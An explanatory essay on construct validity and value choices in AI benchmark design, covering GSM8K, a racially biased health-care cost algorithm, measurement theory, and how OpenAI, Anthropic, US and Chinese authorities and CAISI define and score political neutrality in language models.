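# Construct validity and value choices in AI benchmark design

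## What a benchmark is and what makes it valid

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems and to support claims about them, for instance that one model reasons better than another or is safer to release. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. It also notes that companies now use benchmark scores to advertise new models, and that European law relies on the scores in several places.

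Nobody can observe reasoning or safety directly, so a benchmark designer has to define the quality being measured, choose tasks, decide which answers count as good and turn the results into a number. Psychologists call such an abstract quality a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading a score as a measure of the construct. Evidence can guide many of the designer's decisions, but some are value choices, which evidence alone cannot settle because they depend on which aims, harms or people matter, and how much. For example, counting a needless trip to hospital and a missed heart attack as one error each in a medical advice benchmark is a value choice, even if the designers never thought of it as one.

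### The four parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, distinguishes the construct (which it calls the phenomenon), the task, the metric and the claim that people draw from the results. One of its examples is GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). GSM8K is old for an AI benchmark, and simple enough to examine part by part.

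The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one item, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. Four batches make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person eats 6. The metric is exact match. An output is correct if its final number equals the number in the answer key, and a model's score is the percentage of the 1,000 test items it gets right. The claim in 2021 was that even the largest language models struggled with multi-step mathematical reasoning.

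Operationalising a concept means turning its definition into tasks, an answer key and a scoring rule, and small decisions at this stage change what the score measures. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator that did the arithmetic when a model wrote it in a special format, so scores depended less on arithmetic and more on planning the steps. When they trained a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to output only the final answer, without working, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Exact match also ignores everything before the last number. Cobbe and colleagues, who used the same rule to label solutions for training, point out that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. This may not matter to a user who only wants the answer, but it is a measurement error when the score is used to support a claim about reasoning.

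Validity concerns the claim drawn from a benchmark score. The claim that a model answered 800 of 1,000 problems correctly requires little beyond accurate counting, whereas the claim that it can reason through mathematics in several steps also covers problems that aren't in the test. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated, by what they called naive extrapolation, that a model trained in the ordinary way on their GSM8K data would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to score 80%. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported passing 80% with small models. It used GPT-3.5-turbo to write a large set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in computer code. Training on these raised a model of 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a second model to pick the best of several candidate solutions brought the score above 80%. The score alone can't show whether the small model had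 learned to reason in general or had become very good at one kind of word problem.

### A proxy that failed

A well-documented example of a score that measured the wrong thing comes from American health care. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to rank their patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one that was widely used. Such algorithms covered about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

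The team obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The algorithm used a patient's claims from one year, excluding race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The health system treated this prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

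The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care and patients' experience of the health system explain this gap.

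To measure the effect on admission, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual later health, which an algorithm can't know in advance, so 46.5% is better read as an ideal than as what a new algorithm would achieve. The researchers also trained three predictors on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions.

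The technical error was to treat cost as a measure of need. If the aim is to find the sickest patients, data can show whether cost understates one group's needs, and here it did so for Black patients. The error was also fixable, since a target that combined health and cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758, in the manufacturer's national data.

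Deciding whom the programme should serve was a value choice. Obermeyer and colleagues call the cost target reasonable in itself, since saving money was one of the programme's goals. Avoiding emergencies and treating the most illness are also reasonable goals, and each favours different people. The experiments show which patients enter the programme under each target, but not whether a health system should put saving money or treating illness first.

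The usual checks would not have revealed any of this. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it graded them on how accurately they predicted cost. That comparison was in effect a benchmark, and it had the same flaw as the algorithm because it also treated cost as the correct answer.

### Construct validity and the evidence for it

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier with tests of personality and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after serving on the American Psychological Association committee that introduced the term. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity becomes an issue whenever no available measure of the attribute is fully adequate. An employer who uses a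 block-stacking test to predict assembly-line output can check the predictions against actual output, but a psychologist who says that a test measures anxiety has no such conclusive check.

Cronbach and Meehl's example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network.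 An interpretation of a test is justified when the scores behave as the network predicts.

Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the test's reliable variation. This range is wide, but it is more informative than just calling the test valid.

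Bean and colleagues sort the evidence for a benchmark's validity into kinds, among them:

- Face validity: the test looks like a plausible measure of the construct.
- Content validity: the items cover all the important aspects of the construct.
- Ecological validity: the tasks resemble the real settings that people care about.
- Predictive validity: the scores forecast performance outside the test.
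- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the scores do not track measures of other constructs, except so far as the constructs themselves are related.

These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in strength. GSM8K has face validity, which is weak evidence. Convergence can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) warn in *Measurement and Fairness* that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives false comfort, since two scores that both treat arrests as crimes will agree and share the same mistake. For a result like that of *TinyGSM*, the most useful check may be one that Cronbach and Meehl take from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor one. The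 equivalent for a model is to see whether training on benchmark-style problems also improves its mathematics elsewhere.

Validity is different from reliability, the degree to which repeated measurement under the same conditions gives the same result. Suppose a model can solve 71.4% of new word problems. Benchmark A has 1,000 items, 300 of which leaked into the model's training data. The model answers those 300 from memory, so it gets 300 + 0.714 × 700 ≈ 800 items right. Five runs give 79.8%, 80.1%, 80.0%, 79.9% and 80.2%. Benchmark B uses 100 fresh items in each run, and its five results are 68%, 75%, 71%, 74% and 69%, with a mean of 71.4%. Benchmark A is highly reliable but about 8.6 percentage points too high every time, while Benchmark B's results vary more but are right on average. More runs would make B's average more precise but wouldn't correct A's, because averaging reduces random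 error but not systematic error.

Poor reliability is often the easier fault to notice. Jacobs and Wallach describe how a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave an experienced New York teacher a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Anyone can see that something went wrong, even without a theory of good teaching. The fault in Benchmark A, by contrast, becomes visible only when someone writes new items.

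### Whether consequences count

Specialists in testing disagree about how much "validity" should cover. Messick took a broad view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He applied validity to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, and counted the consequences of those actions as part of the evidence. He named two main threats to validity. A test can leave out parts of the construct, as GSM8K leaves out geometry and proof. Its scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as confusing wording that makes items harder or prior exposure to them that makes them easier.

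Messick held that harm to a group counts against a test's validity only when it happens because the test measures badly. When the harm comes from what people do with an accurate result, he called it a problem of social policy. He wanted the concept of validity to include consequences because telling these two cases apart is part of validation.

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed reducing validity to two conditions: the attribute being measured exists, and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. On this view, validity is a fact about how the test works, separate from whether someone uses it wisely. Shepard (2016) defended keeping critical aspects of test use within the definition, in a journal issue on this disagreement.

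The two positions call for different evidence about AI benchmarks. Someone who follows Borsboom and colleagues would first ask whether a model has a single reasoning ability, and whether differences in that ability cause the differences in GSM8K scores. A "harmlessness" benchmark could fail the first question if the word is only a label for assorted behaviour that people dislike. A follower of Messick would ask what the score will be used for. GSM8K might work well for comparing two training methods but give a school no good reason to buy a model as a mathematics tutor. The seller would need to provide evidence about tutoring, including its effects on pupils.

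The health-care algorithm is a hard case for the narrow definition. Medical need exists, and differences in need cause differences in cost. Read literally, the two conditions therefore hold for cost as a measure of need, even though access to care also affects cost. Messick's framework treats access as irrelevant variation, and the sick patients who missed a place are evidence of it. However, the narrow definition has the advantage of separating a question of fact from a question of ethics, so people who disagree about the ethics can still work on the facts together.

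Bean and colleagues take a middle position. They define validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the construct, and they treat what people do with the score as a separate question. This separation is convenient because the two questions require different evidence. It also makes it easier for designers to treat the effects of their scores as someone else's responsibility, which they cannot do under Messick's definition.

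### How the idea reached AI

Early computing benchmarks had less need of this apparatus. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, recount that buyers in the 1960s ran standard programs on rival computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA and the company IBM promoted shared datasets with a neutral referee for speech recognition and translation, where the test was close to the job itself. Researchers later treated high scores on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tests, as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Jacobs and Wallach then brought measurement theory from the social sciences into computing. They reread the health-care case as a failure of validity, and argued that many technical disputes over definitions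 of fairness are really disputes about values, which the mathematics hides from the people most affected. In 2021 Raji and colleagues applied the same tools to benchmarks. They argue that any dataset is finite, specific and tied to the context of its making, so none can measure a general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The idea has been slow to change practice, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still describes the attention to construct validity in AI evaluation as limited.

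The fact that benchmarks are finite is not enough to support Raji and colleagues' argument, because every psychological test is finite too. Cronbach and Meehl's method exists to support inferences from a few observed behaviours to a quality that extends beyond them. Such an inference needs either a theory that connects the test items to the quality or a defined universe of items to sample from. Raji and colleagues' criticism is much stronger here, because they found that designers of "general" benchmarks had mostly assembled whatever tasks were easy to obtain, with no theory of vision or language behind the selection. This supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, since a benchmark could still measure a broad ability provided that its designers first state what the ability consists of.

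## Defining the concept to be measured

Stating what an ability consists of is a separate job from writing test questions, and benchmark designers often skip it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, whose field has long had to measure disputed things like democracy and ideology. The framework has four levels:

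- The background concept is everything that people mean by a word.
- The systematised concept is the explicit definition that designers choose from among those meanings.
- The measurement instruments put the definition to work. They include instructions for human raters, automatic classifiers and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the scores that come out.

### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues' main example is language model output that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, the designers first choose groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then choose a definition, such as text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Nobody can count threats to dignity directly, so the designers must also connect the definition to something observable. Researchers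 in linguistics and social psychology have identified patterns they can use, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The designers count how often each pattern occurs in an output and add up the counts.

After this work on paper, the designers decide who will do the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be the target, and crowdworkers are cheap but need more training. The designers write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and try them out on a small sample. They must also decide which outputs to collect, because a sample of everyday conversations and a sample of replies to hostile prompts will give different scores for the same model.

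Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 12 comparisons to animals, 8 comparisons to diseases and 30 sentences that call disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues mention the last pattern as one that disabled people might want to add to the list of demeaning patterns. The score is 20 without it and 50 with it. Training the raters better would not settle which score is right, because the disagreement is about what "demeaning" means. Wallach and colleagues call this a conceptual debate, and distinguish it from an operational debate about whether the instruments do what the definition requires. They want to keep the two separate so that more people can take part in the conceptual debate. For example, a disabled person can object to a written list of patterns without being able to read the scoring code.

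When designers build a benchmark without first defining the concept it measures, someone else has to define it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only general definitions of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to interpret them. One crowdworker may count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another does not, and both will have followed the instructions. Concepts that sound purely technical have the same problem. To measure how often a model repeats its training data, a designer has to decide whether a match must be 30 or 50 consecutive tokens (word fragments) long, and whether a translation counts. Those decisions can matter a great deal in a copyright dispute.

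The framework shows where designers make choices but not what they should choose. Its levels are also less separate in practice than on paper. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that cost and feasibility often send designers back to revise the definition, which favors whatever is easy to count. Even a careful definition can do harm. If a company used the demeaning-text score to filter outputs, it might block help that a disabled person wanted in writing about their own life.

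### Words that describe and praise

Some concepts are not only vague but also what philosophers call thick, meaning that they describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that intelligence is a thick concept, in machines as well as in people, so it has no value-neutral definition. Which abilities count as intelligence depends partly on which abilities people think are worth having.

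Some intelligence researchers have tried to avoid value judgments by replacing the word "intelligence" with a calculated statistic, Spearman's g. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the hidden factor that statisticians infer from this shared variation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li respond that g covers only the most general of the three levels at which researchers study ability. Below it are families of abilities, such as working memory, and single tasks, such as repeating a string of digits. Researchers still disagree about what the families are, and some worry that g itself changes with the set of tests used to calculate it. Researchers also make value judgments when they validate the tests. Defenders of IQ tests point out that scores predict health, education and occupation, outcomes they choose because people care about them.

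Defining what an AI benchmark measures involves value choices. SuperGLUE averages results on eight English-language tasks into one score, which its designers present as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding. They chose which tasks to include and gave each equal weight. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer the approach of HELM, a later benchmark whose designers describe their tasks and metrics as contested social constructs and report many scores instead of one.

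A definition can seem correct because people act on it. If schools give more resources to pupils with high IQ scores, those pupils will do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted their success. Similarly, in AI, money and researchers go to the kinds of model that do well on current benchmarks, so nobody knows how well the neglected kinds would do with the same investment.

Defenders of neutral science reply that values can guide the choice of question without biasing the answer. A researcher may study cancer because it causes suffering, but whether a drug shrinks a tumour doesn't depend on the researcher's values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept much of this, so their position is more moderate than it first appears. They hold that once designers have settled the tasks and the standards of validity, only epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, should decide what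 the results show. Admiration for a model's developer, for example, would not justify raising the model's score.

The reply works well for the score itself, because people with opposite politics can run SuperGLUE with the same tasks and answer keys and get the same number. It works less well for the claims people draw from the score. Saying that a model "understands language better" is again praise, although the test showed only that the model did better on eight chosen tasks. A designer could avoid this by reporting only the tasks and the percentage, but the result would then get far less attention.

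The reply also depends on designers settling the question before they see any answers, which they often don't do, and it leaves open how much evidence is enough. When a wrong verdict of "safe" could get someone killed, it is reasonable to demand more evidence for that verdict than for "unsafe", and this demand rests on a judgement about harm. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Designers can reduce the problem by fixing the standard in advance, but they cannot derive it from the data.

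### Whether a benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark compares outputs with correct answers, so a benchmark for ethics would need correct moral answers. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that asks players whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, or the young or the old. A developer could score a car's software by how often it agrees with the majority of players. The score would measure agreement with what those players said they preferred, and the majority could be wrong. Moral dilemmas also make poor benchmark questions, because philosophers construct them to have no agreed answer, in order to show where moral theories and intuitions conflict.

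The deeper argument comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Error theorists believe that all moral claims are false, and non-cognitivists compare them to exclamations, which are neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if realism is wrong, there are no moral facts for an ethics answer key to match. They take no side on realism, but they object that benchmark designers assume it without noticing. Their second argument, which applies even if realism is true, is that no dataset can cover the endless rare situations in the world. A self-driving car in an unfamiliar situation may kill someone, whereas a chess program would only lose a game.

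LaCroix and Luccioni's conclusion is stronger than these arguments can support. If moral realism is contested, designers may be assuming something false, but it doesn't follow that an ethics benchmark is impossible. To establish that, they would have to show that there are no moral truths, or that nobody can know them. The version published in 2025 is slightly more cautious in its outline, but its abstract still says "impossible". The outline now describes the metaethics section as showing which claims researchers take for granted, whereas the draft described it as showing why benchmarking ethics is impossible.

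The argument from rare situations and Raji and colleagues' point that benchmarks are finite share a weakness, which is that they would count against every test. High stakes are a good reason to run more tests and draw more limited conclusions from them. A modest benchmark could stick to cases on which almost all moral outlooks agree, such as refusing to help someone poison a neighbour. Even an error theorist could accept its answer key as a record of widely shared standards. Such a benchmark would not measure how a model handles hard dilemmas, but a failure would still be important evidence about the model.

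LaCroix and Luccioni's practical advice doesn't depend on the impossibility claim. They suggest that researchers stop calling a model ethical and say instead that model M aligns with values V in context C. Values always belong to somebody, so researchers who use this wording have to say whose values they mean. This is an improvement, but readers still have to judge V, because a model could align perfectly with the values of a cruel government. Researchers also have to define V, just as they had to define "ethics".

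### Five official versions of political neutrality

Political neutrality is a good test of this advice, because several companies and governments have recently tried to define it. As a background concept, neutrality can mean keeping one's opinions to oneself, helping each side equally well, holding views in the middle, or stating the facts no matter whom they favour. A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. One contributor to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a model that scored in the exact centre of a political questionnaire would be neutral or just biased towards centrism.

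Another approach is to let users judge neutrality, so that a model becomes more neutral when more people see it as neutral, whatever its answers contain. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true neutrality impossible and describes eight techniques for approximating it.

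OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), both published late in the year, test the companies' own models. In the US government, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued rules for federal buyers of language models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. China's safety standard for generative AI is a useful contrast because it requires political conformity rather than neutrality.

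| Source | What a good result means | Items | Scoring | Who chose the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Little sign of five kinds of bias | About 500 prompts: 100 topics, each from five political angles | A model judge gives 0 (no bias) to 1 | OpenAI, from US party platforms and cultural issues |
| Anthropic | Equally good help for opposing sides | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics | Share of pairs that a model judge finds similarly helpful | Anthropic, from US political debate |
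| US procurement rules | Truthful answers and no ideology built in on purpose | None prescribed | No pass mark; agencies judge vendors' documents | Vendors, for any tests they report |
| Chinese safety standard | Conformity with official values | Banks of questions, some to answer and some to refuse | Minimum pass rates | Providers, within official categories |
| CAISI | Little agreement with CCP talking points | Open questions on Chinese politics and history | Average percentage of talking points a model agrees with | US government evaluators |

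OpenAI defines bias by five kinds of behaviour: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing a political question without good reason. Each topic has one neutral question, two liberal ones and two conservative ones, with one of each pair mild and the other angry. GPT-5 thinking graded the outputs and was also one of the models tested. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on angry ones, with angry liberal prompts having the largest effect. It reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors. Two of those predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107.

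OpenAI based its definition partly on data, identifying the five behaviours by studying its own models' answers to the prompts. This is sensible when the aim is to find and fix faults. But the definition may omit kinds of bias that OpenAI's models don't show or that its staff didn't recognise, and a rival's model could show a lot of such bias and still score well. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even these did not score zero for bias. Either the judge makes mistakes or the scoring rules are stricter than OpenAI's ideal of objectivity.

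OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, and says this is partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in 100 concerned politics, almost 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

Anthropic's test defines neutrality by comparing a model's answers to two requests on one topic from opposite sides, for instance to write a persuasive essay for the Democratic and then the Republican position on health care. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, the judge can rate the first answer as better, the second as better or both as similarly helpful. A pair passes if the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives the last option a probability above 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5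 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) and GPT-5 without one, and warns that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. An archived copy from June 2026 still describes version 1 of the test.

When a request asks the model to argue a position, the judge compares the evidence and persuasiveness of the cases made for each side. This suits a topic like tax rates, where people who agree on the facts can still disagree. If the evidence strongly favoured one side, an honest model would write a stronger case for that side and lose marks. By including a topic, the designers in effect judge that both sides deserve an equally good defence. Anthropic asks for factual accuracy in its account of ideal behaviour, but the headline score rewards symmetry.

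A second measure in the same test has a less obvious problem. Anthropic reports how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5, and says a higher figure means a model considers counterarguments more often. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a yes. But the technical description defines 5 as so much hedging that the position is hard to make out, so the same percentage could reflect fair-mindedness or evasion.

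The American procurement rules are much less specific about measurement. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) contains the instructions for agencies on applying it. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

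The word "intentionally" makes this hard to test. Two models could give identical answers, and only the one whose developer meant to slant them would break that part of the rule. No set of prompts can detect the difference, so it makes some sense that Vought asks for documents about how a model was made. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, guidance for users and a way for them to report violations. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, the results of bias tests and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. Vought mentions pairs of political prompts as an example of a bias test but doesn't prescribe a test, so a vendor could presumably submit its score on one it designed itself.

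The consequences are still serious. Agencies should make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor who refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirements on within that department. CAISI could eventually supply the missing test. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluation when the government buys AI through its USAi platform.

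China's rules are more explicit about what a model should say. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a 2023 government directive requires companies to teach their models to keep to "core socialist values". The safety standard turns requirements like this into banks of test questions with minimum pass rates. A model must refuse some of the questions, while others check that it doesn't refuse too much. This measure is more definite than Vought's memo, since a company can find out before release whether it has passed, but that doesn't make it more neutral. In LaCroix and Luccioni's terms, the Chinese standard is at least clear about whose values V stands for.

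CAISI tests for such values from the outside. It first tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST announced that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as American models did. The rates behind this ratio can be low. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

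In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using more questions and narratives than in its earlier testing, and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones. When tested in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have concluded that the model was close to harmless in this respect.

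CAISI calls the result a "CCP alignment score" but also says that higher means "more censored". Repeating a government's talking points and withholding information are different behaviours, so it is unclear which one the score is meant to measure. CAISI also checks for slant towards only one government, so a model that repeated every talking point of the US State Department could get a perfect score. That is fine for testing whether Chinese models spread Chinese propaganda, which is a reasonable question for an American agency, but it means the score can't show that a model is politically neutral.

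### One answer, different verdicts

Two of OpenAI's prompts are about the US-Mexico border. In one, an angry liberal asks why the country pays for racist militarisation while children die seeking asylum. In the other, an angry conservative calls immigration an invasion and asks why the government doesn't send the military. A model could agree passionately with both users and give each a long answer full of evidence for their side.

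The pair passes under Anthropic's scoring because the two answers are similarly helpful. Both answers fail under OpenAI's because each amplifies the user's stance and leaves out the other side, though neither user asked for a one-sided case. They could pass or fail under the American procurement rules, which allow ideological judgements that the user prompts, but an answer that repeats "invasion" as fact might violate the requirement to be truthful.

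Suppose the model tells both users only that immigration is a complex issue on which people disagree. It has expressed no opinion and taken neither side, so it would probably score well on OpenAI's test, unless the judge counted the answer as a refusal. On Anthropic's test, the pair of answers can pass or fail, depending on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 as a second judge on a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but never engaged with the request, while Claude failed them. The gap between the judges was largest for Llama 4.

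The two judges had the same written criteria, so the criteria must have left part of the definition open, just as StereoSet's designers let crowdworkers decide what a stereotype was. Anthropic reports that the judges agreed on 92% of pairs, but most pairs pass, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this. It is (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic gives κ = 0.55, which with p<sub>o</sub> = 0.92 implies a p<sub>e</sub> of about 0.82. The judges therefore achieved only a little more than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

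When governments set the definitions, they can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. If a user asks whether Taiwan is part of China, a model that states Beijing's position as settled fact would do badly with CAISI and well under the Chinese directive. A model that says Taiwan governs itself and that its status is disputed would probably get the reverse. The two companies' tests would probably not detect the difference, because their topics came from American politics.

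## Choosing the tasks and leaving things out

Even with a better definition of neutrality, the two companies could still have left Taiwan out of their tests, because they would still have had to choose which questions to ask. Bean and colleagues describe the items in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. How the designers choose that sample affects what a score implies about the rest of the set.

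### Four ways to choose items

Bean and colleagues distinguish four sampling methods, which many benchmarks combine:

- Convenience sampling takes whatever is easy to get, such as the questions from an existing exam.
- Criterion sampling applies rules to a larger collection. The designers of one benchmark filtered recent machine learning articles to produce questions about reviewing the literature.
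- Targeted sampling starts from a description of the possible tasks and picks items from chosen parts of it. One team collected news sources with differing opinions to test how well models combine them.
- Random sampling also starts from such a description but leaves the choice to chance. One team sampled informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and asked models to rewrite them in academic prose.

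AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, illustrates the risk of convenience sampling. Contestants can't use calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, which is sensible for a test of mathematical insight. But AI researchers have reused AIME as a benchmark, and Bean and colleagues point out that success with its convenient numbers would not predict success with larger ones, where language models struggle. A problem that requires 12 × 15 can test the same insight as one that requires 4,817 × 9,263, but a model without a calculator might fail only the second.

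Filtering a convenient collection of questions doesn't necessarily make it suitable for a benchmark. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, criticises benchmarks meant to test whether a search system uses the context around a passage. Their designers appear to have taken questions from older datasets and filtered them. Filtering can remove unsuitable questions, but it can't add kinds of question missing from those datasets.

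Random sampling stops designers from favouring items that suit them, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any. It can also easily miss rare cases. If a clinic has 10,000 messages from patients, 50 of them about heart attacks, a random sample of 200 will contain one heart attack message on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which divides the messages into groups and draws a set number from each. The designer could take 50 messages about heart attacks and 150 others, and learn much more about the cases in which a mistake could kill someone. The number of heart attack messages to include is partly a value choice, because each one leaves less room for other illnesses. Sampling the clinic's messages by any method will also leave out people who couldn't reach the clinic.

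### What benchmarks leave out

Every benchmark has omissions, and many are harmless. They matter when someone draws a claim from the score that covers what the designers left out. At least six kinds of thing can go missing:

- People and languages: Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, found that 29 of 30 popular benchmarks were in English only.
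- Settings: SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems that users reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. As Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out, it leaves out reviewing the fix and putting it into use.
- Kinds of work: GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, includes no manual labour, a limit that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, acknowledge.
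- Costs borne by others: the GDPval team's estimate of the money that AI could save leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.
- The conversation around a request: Eriksson and colleagues report criticism of one-time testing, which ignores how people and models interact. GDPval tests models this way, with prompts that supply the full context.
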